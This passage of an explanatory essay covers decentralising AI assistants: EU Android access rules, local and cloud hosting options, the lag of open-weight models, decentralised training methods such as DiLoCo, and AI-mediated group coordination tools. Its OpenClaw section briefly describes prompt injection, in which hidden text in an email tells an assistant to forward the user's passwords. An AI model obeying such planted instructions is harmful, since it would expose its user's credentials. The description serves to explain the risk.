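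The European Union has gone further, though mainly for assistants on phones. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to its Android operating system that its own assistant, Gemini, has. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on gatekeepers, the companies that others must go through to reach users, data or devices. The order covers 11 features, according to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026). If the user consents, any app may use six of them, which include continuous access to the microphone, the camera and the screen's contents. Google may require certification for the other five, which include drafting emails in Gmail and operating other apps by imitating taps and typing.

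Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, so as of late 2026 they are not yet in place. A second order requires it to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and with chatbots that search the web, for a fee based on cost. That sharing starts in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup*. The courts can still review both decisions. The search data could matter as much as the phone features, since an assistant that searches badly will miss a cheaper hotel.

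Independent certifiers will assess each assistant free of charge, and Google must accept their verdict and cannot revoke it. But Google keeps some control over certification because it approves the certifiers, on terms that must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and can withdraw its approval.

Google says the requirements put privacy and security at risk. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple makes a similar objection and is withholding its new Siri AI from the EU. Apple says it offered a safer way to give rivals access, while the Commission says Apple could not meet EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead. The risk is real, because an assistant that can listen through the microphone and act in other apps could do great harm if its maker were dishonest or a criminal took it over. But Google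 and Apple have a commercial interest in keeping this access for their own assistants, so it makes sense for somebody else to decide which rivals are safe.

The Android order binds Google but not the shops whose apps run on the phone. From 2027, Europeans may be able to choose an assistant that can operate any shopping app, but a shop could still forbid this in its terms.

### Who keeps the saving

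Suppose a traveller's assistant finds her a room for £75 instead of £90. Other parties can still take the £15 she saved. The hotel's agent might add a £4 charge that her weaker assistant fails to challenge, and the booking platform might charge outside agents £6 per booking, which her provider passes on to her. If she cannot easily switch assistants, her provider can then raise its own price to take the remaining £5. She keeps most of the saving only if her assistant is about as capable as the hotel's agent, the platform has to admit it on fair terms, and she is free to switch.

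Capability may be the hardest of these to secure by law. A government could fund public models, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, but it could hardly stop a hotel from buying a better one. Users who want an assistant that no company can alter may also have to accept an open-weight model that is less capable than the best ones. The ability to look elsewhere therefore matters more to users, because another offer protects them even if their assistant negotiates poorly.

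A right of access has to include a cap on entry fees, since a platform that must admit every agent could otherwise charge as much as the agent saves. The EU's cost-based fee for search data is one possible model. With such a right, the traveller would gain some power as well as money. She would still have no vote on the platform's rules, but the platform would have to take more care not to drive her away.

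Freedom to switch depends partly on how much information an assistant needs about its user. Simple trades may require very little. In Project Deal, people were broadly satisfied after an interview of less than ten minutes, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. An assistant that had handled his shopping for years would probably have had a record of the first snowboard, and he would want to take that history with him if he switched. The separate data store that Schneier proposes would help with purchases and messages, but less with what the old assistant had learned about his tastes without recording it.

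## Running and training models outside one company's control

Switching assistants gives users little independence if every assistant runs on a company's servers. Whoever runs an assistant can usually read what its user tells it, change its behaviour overnight or withdraw it. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives the example of Amazon's Echo speakers. Owners could stop a speaker from sending data to Amazon until the company removed the option because its new AI features relied on cloud processing.

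An open-weight model avoids part of this problem because nobody can recall a copy that a user has downloaded. The user still needs a machine to run it on, and somebody still has to train the next model.

### Three places to run an assistant

Users can run a model on their own device by downloading its parameters and a program that runs them, and the conversation doesn't have to leave the machine. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* describes a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that works on a phone in airplane mode. The user decides whether to update the model, and can retrain it or keep an old version indefinitely.

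A model's parameters are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell by looking at them whether the developer trained the model to favour certain products or opinions. But a user or auditor who has the parameters can test the model as often as they like, and it will not change between the test and the next conversation.

The main limit is memory. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a top gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes. A model with 753 billion parameters needs about 377 gigabytes. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the price of a top gaming card at under $2,500. Before electricity costs, someone who would otherwise pay $20 a month for a chatbot would need more than ten years to recover the price of the card, and someone who would pay $200 a month would need about a year.

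Data kept on a user's own device can still be exposed. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which took a screenshot every few seconds and stored it locally. A security analysis found that Recall kept messages even after the user deleted them in the original app. Microsoft then made Recall optional and encrypted its database. But Privacy International reports that in April 2025 the researcher Kevin Beaumont could still open the database with only a PIN, and that Recall still captured disappearing messages. Someone who stole the PIN could therefore read messages from the user's friends as well as the user's own data.

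A person or organisation can rent a computer in a data centre and run a much larger open-weight model on it than a personal computer could handle. The customer chooses the model and decides when to change it. The provider can switch the machine off, but the customer can move the same model to another provider, which users of a closed model cannot do. The provider also controls the hardware and could in principle read the data that passes through it, although the contract will normally forbid this.

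If a machine with eight data-centre chips rents for $24 an hour, running it continuously costs about $17,500 a month. That is far too much for one person, but a cooperative of 1,000 people could share it for $17.50 each, provided they do not all need it at once. The members would still have to trust whoever administers the machine, but they could vote out the administrators, which they could not do with a distant company.

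A model can run in a provider's cloud inside a **trusted execution environment**, which is hardware that hides a computation from the machine's own operator and can prove which code is running. The processor encrypts the memory that the program uses, so an administrator who inspects it sees only scrambled data. Before the user's device sends any data, it requests proof of which program is loaded. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip. The device sends the data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches a published one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for an iPhone, works broadly like this.

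The fingerprint proves which program is running, but not that the program serves the user's interests. A protected machine can still run a model that steers people towards sponsored hotels. The fingerprint could, however, help when a provider changes the model after the auditors leave. If it covers the parameters as well as the program, the user's device can refuse any model that the auditors have not tested. The provider could still slant the search results it feeds into the model, so the audit would have to cover those too.

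The user also has to trust the company that made the chip and its keys. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, especially when they had physical access to the machine. An alternative, homomorphic encryption, allows computation on data without decrypting them. But Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, consider it too slow for uses such as detecting fraud as it happens. They add that existing secure methods for running models mostly assume all the data come from one source.

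| | Own device | Rented machine with an open-weight model | Provider's cloud in a trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data? | The user, and anyone who breaks in | The tenant, and potentially the landlord | Not the provider, if the hardware holds and the code sends nothing out |
| Who can change the model? | The user | The tenant | The provider, but the user's device can detect it |
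| Who can switch it off? | The user | The tenant or the landlord, but the tenant can move the model | The provider |
| Main cost | Buying the hardware, and using a smaller model | Hourly rent, and somebody to run the machine | A subscription or the price of a device |

People can also combine these arrangements. For example, a cooperative could run an open-weight model in a trusted execution environment on a rented machine. It would choose its own model and hide its conversations from the company renting out the machine. It would depend on that company only for the machine, and many companies rent out machines.

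### How far behind the open models are

People who run their own models give up some capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had found the previous October. Epoch measured capability with an index that combines results from many tests. It calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

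The four-month estimate is generous to open models because it counts one as caught up if it plausibly matches the older closed model. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch says its estimate may also be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

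Other measurements mostly suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private testers may run open models through outside services that make them perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results: a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and an October 2026 result of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that standard tests run coding models without the software people normally use with them. Six or seven months therefore seems a safer working figure than four.

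Open-weight models may be good enough for some work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But the strongest open-weight models are usually too large to run on a home computer.

For models that fit on one gaming card, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025, and said that it might be somewhat longer in real use. Epoch does not seem to have updated this figure by late 2026. More recent evidence comes mainly from enthusiasts and is less careful, but it all points to fast progress:

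- *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The article calls this a 4.7-fold rise in intelligence, but points on an index do not measure intelligence in that way.
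- In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026), two laptop models passed 90 per cent of the runs in a small coding test, about as many as the much larger closed models did. The laptop models of four months earlier had passed none.
- *Birds don't fly like planes, neither does AI*, an investor's blog post from August 2026, gives a score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis index for Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop. That was a point above GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

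According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, the same as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. A laptop model that scored about the same in August was therefore roughly five months behind GPT-5.4, if both pages used the same version of the index. But by June the best closed model already scored 60.

The index probably makes the laptop model look better than it is. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that it would take roughly 18 months before a single gaming card could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. He may have been far too cautious, but it seems likelier that the index misses much of what the larger model can do, since a small model cannot store as much knowledge and has to work out more of its answers.

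How much a lag of several months disadvantages the user depends on the task. An older model can fill in a claim form or summarise a contract as well as it could when it was released. In a negotiation, the other side's model also matters, as Anthropic's experiment with its employees' belongings suggested. A hotel chain negotiating with the user can rent the newest model.

### OpenClaw and what it still depends on

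OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, shows what people gain by running the software themselves. It runs on a computer the user controls, such as an old laptop left on at home. The user sends it messages through an ordinary chat app, and it can read files, run programs, use a web browser and send email. It keeps notes about the user in plain text files on the same computer.

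These notes make it easier to leave a model provider. Someone who has used OpenClaw with one company's model for a year can connect it to another company's model, or to one on the same machine, and keep the notes. They can also read and correct the notes, which are close to the separate data store that Schneier proposes, though without his outside checks. Since OpenClaw's code is open, programmers can look for hidden instructions and remove them.

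OpenClaw's security problems come from the access that makes it useful. An assistant that reads email will also read messages from strangers, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should summarise from instructions it should follow. A criminal might therefore send an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords. Privacy International warns that even the name of a music playlist might carry such an attack. In early 2026, security researchers also found hundreds of malicious add-ons in its public directory and many installations that their owners had left open to the internet.

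A company with a security team could prevent some of these mistakes. A central provider can also fix a fault for everyone at once, while users who run their own copy have to install the fix themselves. They can limit the damage by giving the assistant its own email account, a small spending limit and no access to their main files, but each restriction also makes it less useful.

OpenClaw also doesn't end users' dependence on large companies. Many people connected it to closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because these handled long tasks better than the models they could run at home. The provider receives whatever text the assistant sends it, and can raise the price or refuse the customer. The chat app belongs to another company, and the maker of the phone's operating system decides what an assistant on the phone may do. In February 2026 OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who knew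 the project best, joined OpenAI. The project remained open source, so others could continue it.

### How DiLoCo trains a model across distant sites

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home still depends on whoever trained it. Developers usually train large models in one data centre, where thousands of chips exchange data over very fast connections. At each training step, the chips work out a small change to every parameter that would improve the model's predictions. They normally have to combine their changes before any of them can begin the next step.

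Decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places, possibly with different owners, linked by ordinary networks. Many such projects build on DiLoCo, a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, typically 500, on its own share of the data.
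3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from, and sends only the accumulated change.
4. An outer step averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model. It also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds, which speeds up learning.
5. Every site receives the updated model and begins again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00. After 500 steps, it has reached 1.20 at one site and 1.10 at another. The sites send changes of +0.20 and +0.10, which average +0.15. Without the movement carried over from earlier rounds, the new shared value would be 1.15. The sites don't need to send the 500 individual adjustments each of them made.

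In the main experiment, eight sites trained for 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps, 128 times in total, instead of after every step. For a larger model, this can determine whether training is possible. A model with 10 billion parameters, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 320 gigabits. Uploading it once over a home connection at 60 megabits per second takes about 89 minutes. Uploading it 64,000 times would take almost 11 years, while 128 times would take about 8 days.

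In this experiment, DiLoCo produced a slightly better model than training that used the same amount of computing but exchanged changes at every step. Douillard and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.02 for DiLoCo and 15.30 for the other method, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. A single computer that made eight times as many updates in a row reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. But the models were very small, with at most 400 million parameters.

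The loss also grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), later work found that going from one site to eight worsened the model as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, training an equally good model across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computing as in one data centre.

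### The largest runs so far

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Each site trained alone for 30 steps at a time, then compressed its changes before sending them. It sent the 64 values that had changed most out of every 4,096 and kept the rest to add to later rounds. Each value took 14 bits, including its position, instead of 32. This compression made each exchange 146 times smaller. Because the sites exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent every change in full at every step. They spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training.

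The computing estimates in the table use the common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The last column compares them with Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Who could contribute | How many times more computing Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
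| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | About 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with suitable hardware | About 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards | About 19,000 |

Covenant-72B, which was trained on computers connected over the internet, scored 67.1 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 per cent. This is an achievement for that method of training, but LLaMA 2 dates from 2023.

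Anyone could join the Covenant training run, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. At least 70 people or groups took part over the whole run, but on average only 17 contributed to each round. A validator scored the changes they submitted and selected which ones to use. Participants exchanged their changes through storage from a single company, Cloudflare. They could leave whenever they liked, but supplying chips did not in itself give them a say over the data or the design.

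The company Pluralis Research opened its run to people with much cheaper hardware. It divided the model into seven stages, so each contributor's machine had to hold only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, joining and leaving more than 1,200 times in all. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre with H100 chips.

Pluralis argues that contributors can own the model together and earn money from it because no single party ever has the complete model. But if nobody can copy the model, users can't run it themselves and would depend on the network, much as they now depend on a company. A central program, the Authorizer, also decides which machines may join. Pluralis's own services saved the state of the run, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no party ever held the whole model. Covenant AI instead published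 its model for anyone to download.

A third kind of run improves an existing model instead of training one from scratch. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems and trained the model on the successful ones. This method suits scattered computers because they can work separately for longer. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

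Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models. The computing used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold a year and close in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen within the decade, because the projects would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days.

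Large companies can use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from cloud companies that spread one run across their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The machines would be spread out, but the company would still make the decisions. DiLoCo lets many owners train a model together, but it doesn't give them an advantage over one owner with many sites.

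### Keeping control of the data

DiLoCo lets each site keep its training data, since the sites exchange only changes to the model. It adapts an older method called federated learning. For example, hospitals can use federated learning to train a shared model without sending each other their patients' records. This partly answers Harari's argument that medical research favours whoever can collect everyone's records in one place. However, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the changes.

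Federated learning usually needs a central coordinator. Singh and colleagues object that the coordinator then controls who may take part and who may use the result. They want participants to organise themselves through shared standards, as websites do. But they also propose a network of "resource-rich super-nodes" to guard against bad actors, and whoever ran those nodes would have some of the coordinator's power.

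A hospital that regrets taking part also has a problem. Once the outer step has averaged its changes with everyone else's, nobody can simply subtract them, because later training builds on the result. The hospital can withhold new data, but what it has already taught the model stays there.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, keeps each data owner's contribution separate. Each owner starts with the same public model and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own data. The public part stays fixed during this training, so experts that different owners train at different times still work together. The developers then combine the experts into one model, where a router selects which experts process each piece of text. The owners never have to train together or show one another their data.

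If an owner withdraws, the operator removes that owner's expert and the rest of the model still works. For example, if a newspaper, a hospital and a law firm have each contributed an expert and the newspaper leaves, the model gets worse at news but keeps most of its ability in medicine and law. The newspaper therefore still has leverage after training, because it can threaten to leave during a dispute over payment.

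The threat to withdraw works only if the operator has to comply. Someone who has downloaded the whole model can keep using the newspaper's expert, so an owner that wants to be able to withdraw has to keep its expert off the public internet or rely on a contract. The operator could also use the expert's answers to train a replacement before the newspaper leaves. An owner is in a strong position if it has something others lack. Single patients or small local papers would have to withdraw together, because losing just one of them would hardly affect the model.

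### What stays concentrated

All these designs depend on chips from a supply chain with very few companies. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI computing in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, counting only chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most such chips, using advanced lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, and almost all of that memory comes from three companies.

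Depending on Nvidia for chips is different from depending on a cloud provider. Nvidia can raise its prices or sell its chips to somebody else, but it does not normally control what people do with a card they have bought, and the card will work for years. A government that restricted chip sales would therefore weaken independent users slowly, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately.

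AI computing is spread across many data centres. The largest held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing in late 2025, and the leading AI developers together did not use most of it in May 2026, according to Epoch. But a few cloud companies own much of the rest, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. A cooperative that rents a machine would probably rent it, directly or indirectly, from one of these companies.

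The most serious dependence may be on pre-trained models. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which can stop publishing them at any time. Alibaba already offers some of its models, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service. If these companies stopped, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year without new ones. Communities could try to train replacements, but Covenant-72B, the largest attempt in the table, only roughly matched a leading open-weight model of 2023.

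## Tools that help large groups act together

A thousand people who each control a capable assistant can still be weaker than one organisation if they cannot agree on what to do. They cannot settle a plan round a table as five people can, and as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965, each member of a large group also has little reason to do the work of organising it.

Suppose a landlord plans to raise the rent on 1,000 flats by £20 a month, which would bring in an extra £240,000 a year. A tenant who spends 300 hours organising the others against the rise saves £240 a year if the campaign succeeds, the same amount she would save if somebody else did the organising. The landlord doesn't have this problem, because it makes one decision and keeps the whole gain.

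AI could make the organiser's job much smaller. Interviewing 1,000 tenants for 15 minutes each would take a person 250 hours, but software could do it in an evening. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues similarly that language models can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep public debate civil, at little extra cost per participant. Tenants could still leave the work to somebody else, but £240 might be reason enough to do five hours of it.

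### Forethought's six tools

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools, roughly in order of how soon developers could build them:

- **Fast facilitation.** Software interviews between 3 and 300 people privately, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises a proposal until it has as much support as possible.
- **Automated negotiation.** Each party has an AI delegate, an agent that represents it. A neutral mediator, also an AI system, looks for deals that every party would accept.
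- **AI arbitration.** An AI adjudicator gathers evidence about a disputed contract and gives a decision with reasons. Either side can pay for a human review or go to court.
- **Background networking.** Assistants look for people whose aims match their users' and suggest introductions.
- **Structured transparency.** An AI system compares an institution's public claims with its internal records and reports any mismatch, without releasing the records. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.
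- **Confidential monitoring.** An AI auditor inspects one party's private data to check that it is keeping an agreement, reports to both sides and then deletes the data.

Forethought thinks fast facilitation is fairly feasible now and that language models can already do basic versions of most of an arbitrator's tasks. But nobody can yet make a negotiation system secure enough for high stakes, or prove that an AI adjudicator is neutral.

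### How a thousand tenants might bargain

The tenants could combine several of these tools. The figures here are invented.

1. Their assistants discover that 40 buildings with different company names on the leases have the same owner, and put the tenants in touch.
2. Each tenant's delegate asks what the tenant wants and what they would give up for it.
3. A mediator combines the answers into a proposal, and the tenants approve it or object until most of them support a version.
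4. Each tenant pledges to refuse the new lease, on condition that at least 700 tenants do the same. Someone who refused alone would simply lose the flat.
5. A delegate for the whole group negotiates with the landlord, and the tenants vote on the result.
6. An auditor checks the landlord's repair records, and an arbitrator settles disputes too small to take to court.

The mediator could find a deal that a simple vote would miss. The obvious demand is to take £15 off the monthly rise for all 1,000 tenants, which would cost the landlord £15,000 a month. But suppose 600 tenants live in cold buildings and value new heating at £25 a month each, and it costs the landlord £10 a month per flat. If those tenants get heating and the other 400 get the £15, the tenants gain £21,000 a month instead of £15,000, and the landlord pays £12,000 instead of £15,000.

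The mediator needs honest answers to find this deal, but a tenant might exaggerate how cold her flat is. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can ensure honesty is always the best strategy without giving up many good deals. The mediator also learns the highest rent each tenant would accept, so the tenants would be foolish to use a mediator that the landlord supplied.

The landlord could defeat the pledge too, by paying tenants to withdraw. If 740 tenants sign it, the landlord has to persuade only 41 to withdraw. It could offer each of them £290 a month and still pay less than £12,000. Even if all 1,000 signed, it could offer 301 of them nearly £40 each, which is more than the deal is worth to any of them. The tenants could prevent this by making the pledge binding after a certain date, but they would then lose some of their freedom to leave.

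### Trials of AI mediation

The best-known test of AI as a mediator used the Habermas Machine, a system that a team led by Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each participant privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes. The participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for them to rank.

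This simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

In 75 of the groups, a sixth person acted as mediator. These mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Across the main experiments, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

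The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority views. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their views had about 29 per cent of the weight in the first statement and 36 per cent in the revised one. But the participants had little to lose by agreeing with a statement, and they were not bargaining with anyone outside the group.

A later experiment with money at stake was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide a $7,200 donation among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups largely agreed without them. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although they did not share turns in the conversation more evenly with one.

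The facilitators also changed where the money went. One reduced the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity, so someone who deliberately used a facilitator to steer a group might have a larger effect.

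Delegates that act while their users are away may also make a group's opinions more alike. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where 159 AI agents took part in 140 deliberations. Agents that relied on what they remembered about their users wrote more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed them about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a scale where identical texts score 1, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. If these agents were expressing the model's views instead of their users', a thousand delegates would add much less independent judgement than a thousand people.

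Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system ever revised one. The tenants' delegates should therefore ask about the rent dispute itself, and each tenant should have to approve the pledge before it counts.

Low and colleagues also found a tension between statements that represent everyone and statements that somebody can act on. A landlord, for example, can agree to "fair rents and good maintenance" without changing anything. The site's voting method chose the most representative statements, but two AI judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how specific and practical they were. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents less well.

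*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That reluctance could be a problem for a pledge that needs 700 signatures.

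### The same tools in the wrong hands

Forethought warns that companies could use these tools to fix prices, criminals to organise, and a small group to plot a coup. It also worries that automated agreements will replace social ones that give people more reason to behave decently.

Small groups already find it easy to talk, so easier communication should help large groups more. But conspirators face a different obstacle, mutual distrust. Suppose four cement companies secretly agree to charge £100 a tonne. Each could win customers by quietly selling at £95, and this temptation often breaks up cartels. The tool that lets tenants check on repairs could hold this cartel together. Acting as a confidential auditor, it could inspect every company's sales and tell the others only whether that company had kept to the agreed price.

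Privacy creates a similar dilemma in background networking. If too many people can see what users want, companies and governments can use the information for surveillance, but if nobody can see it, criminals can find partners safely. Forethought suggests filters that control who can see which data, though it does not claim to know the answer.

It nevertheless argues for building defence-favoured versions, which would help people protect themselves more than they help others harm or dominate them. It gives three main reasons. Better coordination could bring very large benefits, including helping the rest of society organise against misuse. Somebody will probably build these tools anyway, so careful developers can influence which versions spread. And some versions seem hard to misuse, such as open facilitation, or publicly available software that looks for loopholes in an organisation's rules.

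Expecting somebody to build the tools anyway is a reason to influence their design, but not to speed up all of them. Forethought also expects wealthy users to adopt the more expensive tools first and very large groups to adopt them late. A tool that would eventually help tenants more than landlords could therefore help landlords for several years first.

### Questions that separate the versions

A designer could ask four questions about a proposed tool. They follow from the difference between the tenants and the cement companies, but Forethought does not set them out in this form.

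| | Tenants' pledge | Cement cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit grow with the number of participants? | Yes, because the landlord can replace a few tenants but not hundreds | Not once the cartel controls the market, and each extra member is another possible informer |
| Does the tool need secrecy? | For personal details, but not for the demands | Yes, even for the existence of the agreement |
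| Can outsiders inspect the agreement? | Yes | No |
| Can members leave? | Yes, until the pledge becomes binding | Yes, unless the others can punish them |

Designers can also use the questions to work out how to change a tool. A confidential auditor could be built to check only agreements that the parties had put on a public register. The tenants could register theirs, but the cement companies would be publishing evidence against themselves if they did the same. This would work only if the companies could not get an auditor without the restriction, which will be hard to ensure if they can run an open-weight model.

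Groups sometimes have good reason for secrecy. Dissidents in a dictatorship may have to hide that they are organising at all, and a tool that exposed them would favour the government. Freedom to leave is not always desirable either, since a police force, for example, should not be able to withdraw from public oversight whenever it dislikes the findings. The right to leave matters most for people who would otherwise come under somebody else's power.

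The answers to these questions will not always match the law. For example, if a thousand small farmers used the tenants' software to agree on the price they charge a supermarket, they could break competition law in many countries, unless an exemption such as one for farmers' cooperatives covered them.

A tool can also do harm even when the answers to all four questions are good. Nine hundred tenants could openly agree to ask the landlord to move all the repair costs onto the other hundred. The questions help to identify tools that let a few people dominate many, but not tools that let a majority harm a minority.

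### Requiring several people to approve

Even if the tenants choose a good tool, somebody has to maintain it. An administrator who could change the mediator without anyone else's approval could make it favour the landlord. The tenants can reduce this risk with a **k-of-n rule**, under which at least *k* of the *n* keyholders must approve an action.

Suppose they choose five keyholders: two tenants, a lawyer, an engineer and someone from a housing charity. Each has a secret digital key. When the engineer writes an update, the keyholders who approve it sign it with their keys. The tenants' devices check the signatures and install the update only if at least three of the five have signed (a three-of-five rule).

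Neither the engineer acting alone nor a thief who steals two keys can now change the mediator. The group can still make updates after losing two keys, whereas under a five-of-five rule, one lost key or one stubborn person could block every update. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each key, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 0.12 per cent.

A similar rule can protect a secret, such as the key to an encrypted list of the tenants' names. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. To protect the number 7, for example, one can choose the curve

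f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

and give the five keyholders its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these points determine the curve, and so its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Two points fit many different curves. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret. But whoever combines three shares can then keep a copy of the secret, whereas every new software update needs new signatures.

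Three keyholders who collude can do whatever one administrator could do before. The landlord might bribe them, or a government might threaten them. Choosing keyholders from different organisations and countries makes this harder, because the same threat is less likely to work on all of them. Keyholders also provide little protection if they sign whatever the engineer sends, so at least three of them need to be able to check an update themselves or have their own experts check it.

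Whoever appoints the keyholders can defeat the rule without bribing anyone. If the head of the tenants' association can replace them at will, she can appoint three friends and control every update. A 2 per cent chance that she does so would raise the overall risk from 0.12 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, however well the keyholders guard their keys. The tenants could elect the keyholders at different times and require three existing keyholders to approve any replacement. But three dishonest keyholders could then keep themselves in place, so the tenants also need a way to remove them.

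Publishing every update two weeks before it took effect would give tenants time to inspect it, vote out the keyholders or stop using the mediator. Urgent security fixes could not wait that long, so tenants would also need a faster procedure for emergencies. Anyone trying to take over the mediator would then have a reason to declare an emergency, since doing so would leave tenants less time to respond.

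## What happened to earlier decentralising technologies

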